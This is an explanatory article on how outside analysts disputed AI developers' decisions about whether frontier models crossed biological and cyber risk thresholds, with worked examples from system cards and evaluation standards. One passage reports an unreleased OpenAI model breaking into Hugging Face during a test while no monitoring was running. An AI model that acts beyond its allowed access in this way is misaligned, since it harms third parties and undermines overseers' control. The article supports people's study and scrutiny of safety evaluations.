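# Outside disputes over whether frontier AI models crossed reported risk thresholds

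## How developers decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, have published safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Each framework lists levels of dangerous capability, called risk thresholds, and the protections that each level requires. When a new model is ready, the developer tests it and states whether it has reached a threshold. This threshold determination usually appears in the system card, the report on safety tests that the developer publishes with the model.

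The developer writes the threshold, picks the tests, runs most of them and decides whether the model has crossed it. Between 2024 and 2026, people outside the companies disputed many of these decisions. Some thought a developer had missed a danger, and others thought it had exaggerated one.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared these documents with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to the study, a good framework rests on if-then rules. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, protections of a set strength must be in place, and a developer that cannot provide them should pause. The frameworks scored between 8% and 34% on 65 criteria, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.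 The low scores are perhaps unsurprising, since the study judged a young field by the standards of older ones. It also assessed what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, it found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

### The thresholds

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The later version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds in each of three areas. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with Critical capability opens a route that has no ready precedent. (The older labels "low" and "medium" disappeared in this version, because they had played no operational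 role.)

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone |
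| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or brings a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If a model reaches High capability in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have security controls, and it must add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model externally. For High capability in self-improvement, only the security controls are required. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

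Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the original policy of September 2023 grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, kept this scheme, and several disputes from 2025 concern its third level, ASL-3. In February 2026, Anthropic moved away from the scheme and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

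The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and then use it. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches it if the team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, and could then design and deploy a new weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, so readers have to check which version was in force when the company made a given determination.

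Anthropic also has an automated-research threshold, which a model can cross in two ways. It could be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or the pace of AI progress could double, so that two years of progress happen in one, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic compares the pace with both the expected pace and the fastest one seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubled progress would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Evidence that researchers work twice as fast would not by itself show that a model has crossed the threshold, since doubling the input need not double the progress.

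Google DeepMind's thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced them alongside "early warning evaluations", tests meant to give notice before a model reaches a critical level. The second version of its Frontier Safety Framework added an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a critical level may be near. A model can therefore reach the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. In April 2026 the company added an earlier stage, tracked capability levels, at which assessment and protection begin once a risk becomes significant, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

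### From a threat model to a determination

Developers go from a feared harm to a set of protections in eight steps: a threat model, a threshold in words, a choice of tests, elicitation, a score, an interpretation, a determination and the protections themselves. For example, a hypothetical developer might have one threshold, which its model, Heron, reaches if it can "significantly help" a person with basic training in biology to make a known biological weapon.

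That wording depends on a threat model, an account of who might do the harm and how. Heron's developer assumes a lone actor with a degree and little money, whose main obstacle is laboratory work that keeps going wrong. A biologist outside the company might reply that obtaining the materials is harder, or that a small group is the more likely threat. If the threat model is wrong, even good tests will measure the wrong thing.

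The threshold's wording leaves open how much help counts as significant and what that help should be compared with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its High biology threshold, while Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its novel weapons threshold. The choice matters because uplift, the improvement a model makes in a person's ability to do harm, shrinks as the baseline improves. Heron might add almost nothing compared with a rival's latest model but a good deal compared with a 2021 search engine.

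Heron's developer next chooses a test of 100 questions about failed laboratory procedures. Human experts answer 40 correctly on average, and the developer decides in advance that 50 correct answers would suggest that Heron has reached the threshold. OpenAI similarly sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests and checks the results with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by experts. But its framework contains no details of the tests, as an analyst pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders often learn what the test was only when they see the result. They may then object that written answers reveal little about practical laboratory work, or that the questions had leaked into the training data.

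Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything the model can do. Heron refuses many of the questions, so the developer prepares a variant that does not. This variant scores 38 with no tools and one attempt per question, and 46 with a search tool and better instructions. Someone determined to misuse a model would try as hard as the developer, and perhaps harder, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. An outsider with access to Heron can repeat the test with better tools, or ask whether the developer tested the released model or an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training).

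The score is then 46, but that figure is itself uncertain. If the 100 questions are a random sample of the relevant problems, chance alone gives a margin of error of about ten points either way (1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.10). Heron's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 56%, which includes the 50% cut-off. Errors in the answer key would widen that range.

The developer interprets Heron's score of 46 as evidence that the model cannot significantly help a novice, because the score is below 50. A critic could find the same score alarming because it is higher than the experts' 40, and could ask where the figure of 50 came from. What a score shows also depends on the kind of test. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so failing one is evidence of safety, but passing does little to settle whether a model is dangerous.

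The developer then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and no formula obliges it to follow the score. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed a threshold or has not, or ask for more research. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and Google DeepMind (2025) also describes holistic assessments. This is sensible because test results can mislead in either direction, but an outsider who has every score may still be unable to reconstruct the decision. Suppose Heron's developer announces that the model has not reached the threshold and mentions that its own experts agree. Outsiders would not know how much weight the experts' opinion carried or whether any of them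 dissented.

The developer's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold determines which protections the model needs. Heron goes on sale without the filters for biological questions that a positive finding would have required. The developer could instead have made a precautionary upgrade, applying the stronger protections because it could not rule out the danger. In either case, outsiders can check whether the promised protections exist and work.

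OpenAI followed most of this sequence with its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it tightened controls before reaching a final view. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and built complete attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, its first determination at that level. The evidence it described is strong, but the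 threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI relied on its own judgement to conclude from these examples that Astra met that standard.

### What a dispute can be about

In the study of testing, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so a test has no validity apart from its use. Heron's 46 might be sound evidence that the model knows a fair amount of laboratory practice, but poor evidence that it could not help make a weapon. The second claim depends on every step in the reasoning being sound, from the threat model onwards.

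An outsider can dispute whether the score is right. If a university team gives Heron better tools and gets 61, the developer's score of 46 was too low a measure of what the model can do. Another outsider may accept the 46 but dispute the developer's interpretation of it, perhaps by showing that novices with Heron's help succeed at real laboratory tasks. A third may object that the developer didn't follow its policy. If Heron's developer had promised a trial with novices before every release and then skipped it, it would have broken its promise even if the model were harmless. California now provides for fines when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives such complaints legal weight. A company can also report a correct score and follow its policy fully but still be wrong about the danger.

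Rerunning a test requires access to the model, and sometimes to a version that does not refuse requests. Questioning an interpretation requires expertise and a full account of the test. A complaint about policy requires the text of the framework and a record of what the company did. Some of this information is scarce in public reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for stating what the testers had examined, 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the testers were chosen and paid. The grades cover only how fully the reports described the work, and the newest report dates from February 2025, but the missing details are ones a reader would use to decide how far to trust a model's test score.

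Outsiders differ in what they can see. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and specialist evaluators such as the non-profit METR test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company. Watchdog groups such as AI Lab Watch mostly compare published documents with published promises. Independent analysts do similar work, often on blogs and forums and within days of a release. Journalists sometimes obtain accounts from people inside the companies, which the other groups don't have.

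### The two ways to be wrong

When developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, they can underestimate or overestimate its danger. Underestimates largely harm people who had no part in the decision, such as those injured by a weapon or whose systems are broken into. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had no monitoring running on it because it had underestimated the model. The mistake harmed Hugging Face first, but OpenAI also had to halt work and rebuild systems.

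If a developer overestimates a model's danger, its precautions burden the company and its customers for little gain in safety, and people defending computer systems go without a useful tool. Astra gives an idea of the size of this burden, whether or not one agrees with the determination. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and reported delays to its research. It also warned users that the extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

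With a given test, a developer can reduce missed dangers only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. If Heron's developer had set its cut-off at 40, Heron would have counted as dangerous, but so would some harmless models with similar scores. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time and money, and a company about to release a product has little time. The developer also bears all the losses from caution immediately, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on others, perhaps years later. Outsiders therefore have reason to scrutinize findings of safety most closely, although findings of danger can be just as badly supported.

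## Strong scores and unexplained conclusions in published reports

Readers without access to a model can still check whether the results in its system card support the developer's conclusion. One of the earlier detailed challenges based on a system card concerned o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

OpenAI's framework at the time rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model was medium if it could help experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. It was high if it could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, do the same. OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview medium in biology. It accepted that the model could help experts with planning, but concluded that non-experts would still lack "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". If the rating had been high, OpenAI could not have released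 the model until safeguards brought the risk down to medium.

Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, asked what evidence supported the claim about laboratory skills. (Luca Righetti then worked at Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of the tests in question.) OpenAI was developing a test in a real laboratory, but it released o1-preview before the test was finished and relied on three sets of multiple-choice questions instead. Righetti treated these as rule-out tests, which would support OpenAI's conclusion if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and o1-preview clearly failed them.

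| Test | GPT-4o (OpenAI's previous model) | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 57% | 73–75% near the end of training, 81% in the final version | About 79%, using the internet |
| Tacit knowledge: details that people usually learn only by working in the field | 67% | 67–69% | No figure in the system card |
| Cloning Scenarios: predicting the results of multi-step work with DNA (33 questions) | 39% | 36–39% | 60%, using specialised software |

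On ProtocolQA, o1-preview did about as well as the experts. OpenAI did not mention the experts' score, which Righetti took from the researchers who created the test.

No expert score was available for the tacit knowledge test, so outsiders could not tell whether o1-preview's 69% was a pass or a failure. A few months later, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* gave expert scores for what appears to be the same test. The experts' consensus score was 80%, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview did better than about four in five individual experts but worse than their consensus.

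o1-preview fell clearly short only on Cloning Scenarios, and even that score has a margin of about 17 points either way from chance alone, because the test has just 33 questions. Failure on this test would also be the least reassuring, because a model could fail its questions and still be a useful tutor for a beginner. FutureHouse, the research organisation that built the test, wanted to measure help for professional biologists, who needed 10 to 60 minutes for a typical question.

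Righetti also doubted that a model's own score was the right thing to measure. In earlier OpenAI tests, novices with internet access scored 20–30% on long biology questions, and 50–70% when they could also use GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone seems to have scored close to zero, although OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between tests.

The o1-preview system card also reports a result directly relevant to laboratory skill. OpenAI asked biologists to compare the model's answers with those of human experts. In 74% of comparisons, the biologists thought the procedure from a version of o1-preview without safety training would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. Opinions about written procedures are much weaker evidence than an experiment, but this result is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's reason for the medium rating.

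None of this shows that o1-preview could have helped a novice make a weapon. Righetti concluded only that the published tests did not show whether the model was high risk, and that perhaps OpenAI could not tell either. Righetti also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make this criticism possible, which other companies had not done.

### The reports of spring 2025

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, extended this kind of criticism to three companies. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results and a conclusion but usually did not explain how they got from one to the other. (He also criticised the companies' elicitation, which is a separate complaint.)

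Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities because it did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages. The company mentioned open-ended probing but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google believed the model was weaker than a human expert or believed it was safe even if stronger.

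Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, later compared Google's scores with expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of a virology test. Even so, a reader would not reach Google's conclusion from the only scores it published. Google may well have based that conclusion on the open-ended probing, which readers could not assess.

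Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more detail, including threshold scores for many of its tests. The company thought that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" and did not need the stronger ASL-3 protections. According to Stein-Perlman, the report mostly did not explain what the threshold scores meant or which tests had determined its conclusions, and at least two of the thresholds were absurd. Anthropic also noted repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this is weak support for its conclusion about Sonnet 4, because a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

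Stein-Perlman also noticed a change from Anthropic's previous report. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had judged that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA, was saturated, meaning models scored too high for it to rule out danger any longer. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic wrote that its models were below the threshold but did not mention the earlier judgement. Anthropic may have had a good reason for this change, but it did not explain it to readers.

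Stein-Perlman's main example from cybersecurity was Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI tested it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Given 12 attempts at each exercise, it solved 70% of the professional-level ones. OpenAI judged that this met its indicator for medium risk but not for high risk, and did not disclose what score would have met the high-risk indicator.

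Stein-Perlman wrote that Deep Research had reached 70% without using the internet. OpenAI reported 70% for the released version with browsing and 47% without it. He may have meant another version, without safety training, which OpenAI had tuned for the test without browsing. The difference matters because the model sometimes found published solutions online, and when OpenAI removed those cases, the success rate on a single attempt fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. The lower figures are less alarming, but the criticism still holds because a reader cannot tell whether 47% is close to the cut-off for high risk or far below it.

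Stein-Perlman left out OpenAI's reason for discounting the scores. A capture-the-flag player has one well-defined task and knows that a flaw exists, whereas a real attacker has to find and combine several flaws while avoiding the defenders. This is a good reason not to infer danger from a high score, but it does less to show that Deep Research is safe, because OpenAI had not tested it on anything closer to a real attack.

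OpenAI ran more realistic tests on o3, a later model. It built two simulated networks, and o3 could not complete the attack on either unless given partial solution code. Stein-Perlman did not find this sufficient, but it is a better argument than the one for Deep Research. He was also less worried by Google's cybersecurity results, which he thought were low enough to suggest safety, although Google had not said what results would change its conclusion.

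### The missing step in OpenAI's argument about o3

The biology section of OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) is a good worked example because it includes human scores for three of its four tests.

The first test consists of long written questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat. A version of o3 that did not refuse requests scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI noted that the test was "reaching saturation". On 350 questions about failed virology experiments, o3 scored above the human average of 40%, as did every other model OpenAI tested. For the third test, OpenAI rewrote the 108 ProtocolQA questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. Every version of o3 scored below the scientists' consensus of 54%, but a version that could browse the web and did not refuse requests beat the median scientist's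 42%. On the tacit knowledge test, o3 scored below the experts' consensus of 80% but above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%.

Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on the last three tests. This is too strong, since o3 fell short of the consensus on two of them, although it compared well with individual experts.

OpenAI concluded from these results that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 had not reached the High threshold.

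The argument lacks a premise about how well a model must score on these tests before it can meaningfully help a novice. The conclusion would follow from the scores if OpenAI had added a sentence such as "We would expect a model with High capability to beat the expert consensus on both the protocol test and the tacit knowledge test, and o3 beat it on neither."

A biologist could then dispute the premise, because beginners learn from individual tutors, and a tutor as good as the median scientist might be all that a novice needs. By that standard, at least one version of o3 did well enough on all three tests with human scores to support a High determination. The published scores therefore fit either conclusion, depending on a judgement that OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI may well have had such a criterion internally, since in 2024 it was already using "indicators" that linked test results to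 risk levels, and its 2025 framework provides for indicative thresholds.

A system card alone cannot show which premise is true. If novices need much more than a median scientist's advice, OpenAI was right about o3 but explained itself badly. Stein-Perlman went a little further and thought the results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous capabilities. But that inference assumes that a model that answers test questions well can also give a novice real help, and critics have no more support for this assumption than developers do. The criticism shows that OpenAI's argument was incomplete, which is a reason to ask for more evidence but not yet a reason to think o3 is dangerous.

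OpenAI's later decisions don't settle the question. In June 2025, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). In July it treated a new product as High, though it stated in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Stein-Perlman found in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025) that the product performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. Similar results had led to different classifications within about three months, so the scores alone probably didn't decide either one.

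### Readers' objections

Some readers of Stein-Perlman's post doubted that the problem mattered. When one asked "So what?", Stein-Perlman replied that he did not know. He did not expect test results to have much effect on what the companies did, and was unsure whether the results helped governments. But he thought that companies needed to be good at this before their models became very dangerous, and that they were not improving. This is a fairly weak case for the criticism's practical importance, though it doesn't affect whether the criticism is correct.

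Another reader found the argument circular and asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation. That is a fair question about the quality of the tests, but it matters much less to the complaint about missing explanations, because a company could address that complaint by stating whatever standard it used.

A third reader defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be of little practical use. If so, Anthropic was right to demand extremely high scores before worrying. But the same reader could not see why, on this view, Anthropic would treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. The defence is plausible, but it is the kind of premise that Stein-Perlman wanted companies to state. If high scores are such weak evidence of practical usefulness, a company whose model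 does well needs other evidence to conclude that the model is safe.

A more practical objection is that developers cannot safely publish everything a critic would like to see. Details of a biological test could help someone misuse a model or draw attention to a dangerous idea. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) accepted this in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and proposed that developers leave sensitive details out of the report, share them with an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body.

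### The comparison with the STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and scored, elicitation, the model's performance, the human baseline and how the results were interpreted. One criterion is that the developer should state what results would have led it to a different conclusion, which OpenAI did not do in its argument about o3.

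In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate it. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the ratings, settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalizing the results.

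Companies disclosed more about some tests than others. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for the rewritten ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for the long written questions. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Between them, the companies at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each could improve a good deal by copying the others. No company met the remaining seven. For three of these, Reed and colleagues considered why a developer might withhold the information and suggested what it could do instead.

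| Missing from all three reports | Why a developer might withhold it | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| An example question from a test | It could reveal sensitive information, or end up in training data | Publish a single question, with details such as the name of a pathogen removed |
| A full description of elicitation | It could help attackers or have commercial value | Give the details to an independent body, which confirms publicly that the work followed best practice |
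| The results that would have changed the conclusion | The developer weighs all the evidence together and may find it hard to fix a rule in advance | Publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and revise it when necessary |

The security objection is strongest for the first two items and much weaker for the third, since a sentence like the one suggested for o3 contains no instructions a weapon-maker could use. A developer might still hesitate to publish a criterion because outsiders would hold the company to it. Reed and colleagues answered that the criterion need not be binding, but a company that published one and then ignored it would at least have to explain why.

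The researchers also found a case where a test's format affected what readers could learn from the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology questions, which suggests no progress. It had asked the models to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is harder. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement in a skill relevant to the High threshold that the easier format had concealed. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI can hardly have ignored it.

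The study covers only three reports, and its grades involve judgement. All three researchers had helped write the standard, and Righetti had also written the criticism of o1-preview, so the study is not an independent check on that line of argument. STREAM measures how fully a company reports its tests, so a report can get a low grade even if the tests were excellent and the conclusion was correct.

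### Criteria in later reports

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, and some later documents support this. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* described the company's threat modelling, which looks for scenarios in which the model could give meaningful help towards severe harm. This gives readers some idea of why a test might be relevant, but they still need to know what result would count as dangerous.

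By 2026, developers were explaining more of their reasoning, but the decisive criterion was still largely a matter of judgement. OpenAI's September 2026 account of Astra is much fuller than its account of o3, but it does not specify how many systems count as "many". Anthropic has admitted that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will be decisive, which is at least more candid than reporting "below the thresholds" without explanation.

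## Upgrades made because danger could not be ruled out

When test results fit either conclusion, a developer can make a precautionary upgrade instead of declaring the model safe or dangerous. Such an upgrade rests on the claim that the developer's tests have not shown the model to be below the threshold. This claim is easy to support because poor tests make it true even if the model is harmless.

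Anthropic's policy, as described in its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, required the higher level of protection if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applied the same protections to models that had crossed the threshold and models for which Anthropic had not ruled this out.

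### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it had never used before, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The ASL-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, and wrote that it might return the model to ASL-2 after more testing. It ruled out the need for ASL-4, although critics questioned whether it had defined that level.

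Anthropic had partly decided to upgrade Opus 4's protections before it had the model's test results. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next, most advanced model would get stronger protections even if the company had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice running them. The upgrade alone is therefore weak evidence about Opus 4, and the test results matter more.

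The most direct test was an uplift trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use one of the models with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm with biosecurity staff, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each score by the control group's, giving an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

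In its threat analysis, Anthropic had judged an uplift of 2.8 times or less to be an acceptable risk. Opus 4 was within that limit, but the company considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That seems right, given how small the groups were. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of about 2.9. However, every plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4.

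The upper threshold is harder to defend. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times the baseline score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4 times, and no model could have crossed the threshold. The system card does not give the range of possible scores.

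| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge (33 questions) | Better than experts on more than 80% of questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
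| Designing DNA that evades screening | A usable design that also evades screening, for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level |

Opus 4's results against these lines conflicted. On the first long virology task, in which a model works through the steps of acquiring a pathogen, it scored above the level that was supposed to establish danger. Anthropic wrote only that the result increased its concern. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 scored well below the line and slightly below Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

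Expert opinion seems to have mattered a good deal. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. But Deloitte also found critical errors in both models that would have prevented many attackers from succeeding.

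Anthropic argued for treating Sonnet 4 differently because it was little more capable than Sonnet 3.7. Its uplift was 1.70 times, close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53, and Deloitte found the two models similar. This argument has two weaknesses. Anthropic ran the uplift trial on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. And both of Sonnet 4's scores on the long virology tasks were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. The system card says that Sonnet 4 remained below the line for ruling danger in, but the test rules danger out only if a model scores below the lower line. The separate treatment is defensible on the evidence as a whole, but a strict reading of "cannot rule out" would probably have included Sonnet 4 too, at least until Anthropic had done more testing.

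### What a passed test shows

Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, and passing one is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless models pass a certain test. Suppose also that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, has a 20% chance of being dangerous before it takes the test. Out of 1,000 models like Heron, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless.

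| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 190 | 480 | 190 / 670 ≈ 28% |
| Fail | 10 | 320 | 10 / 330 ≈ 3% |

If Heron fails, its developer can be fairly confident that it is safe, but if it passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 20% to 28%.

The test becomes less informative as models improve, because more harmless models pass it. Once harmless models also pass 95% of the time, the test is saturated, and the chance of danger is 20% whether a model passes or fails. This had more or less happened with the virology questions that included images. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average, so Anthropic learned almost nothing when Opus 4 did the same. Ho and Berg similarly concluded that, on biology benchmarks generally, a poor score is reassuring but a good one is "highly ambiguous".

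Biology tests draw on much the same knowledge, so a harmless model that passes one will often pass the others. Running more of them therefore helps less than running independent tests would. If Heron passed three, the chance that it is dangerous would rise to roughly 28%, compared with about 50% if the results were independent.

Passing a rule-in test is strong evidence of danger, because few harmless models pass. If half of dangerous models pass but only 2% of harmless ones do, a pass raises the probability that Heron is dangerous from 20% to about 86%. Anthropic describes such tests as much harder to run, since they typically involve trials with people. A developer that relies mainly on rule-out tests should therefore expect that its models' skill at biology will, by itself, eventually leave it unable to say whether they are dangerous.

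### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) argues that earlier models were already close to High, and that recent improvements could together take a model over the threshold even if each one might look minor.

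This argument guards against a real mistake, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before could pass a threshold without ever seeing a large jump. But it doesn't identify the step that mattered, and OpenAI's own tests showed little sign of one. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on the virology questions. Its score on the rewritten ProtocolQA was the best of any model tested but still below the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI also lowered o3's score on that test from 43% after further work to remove contamination. The evidence for danger from ProtocolQA was therefore weaker than it had looked in April, when OpenAI decided that o3 was not High.

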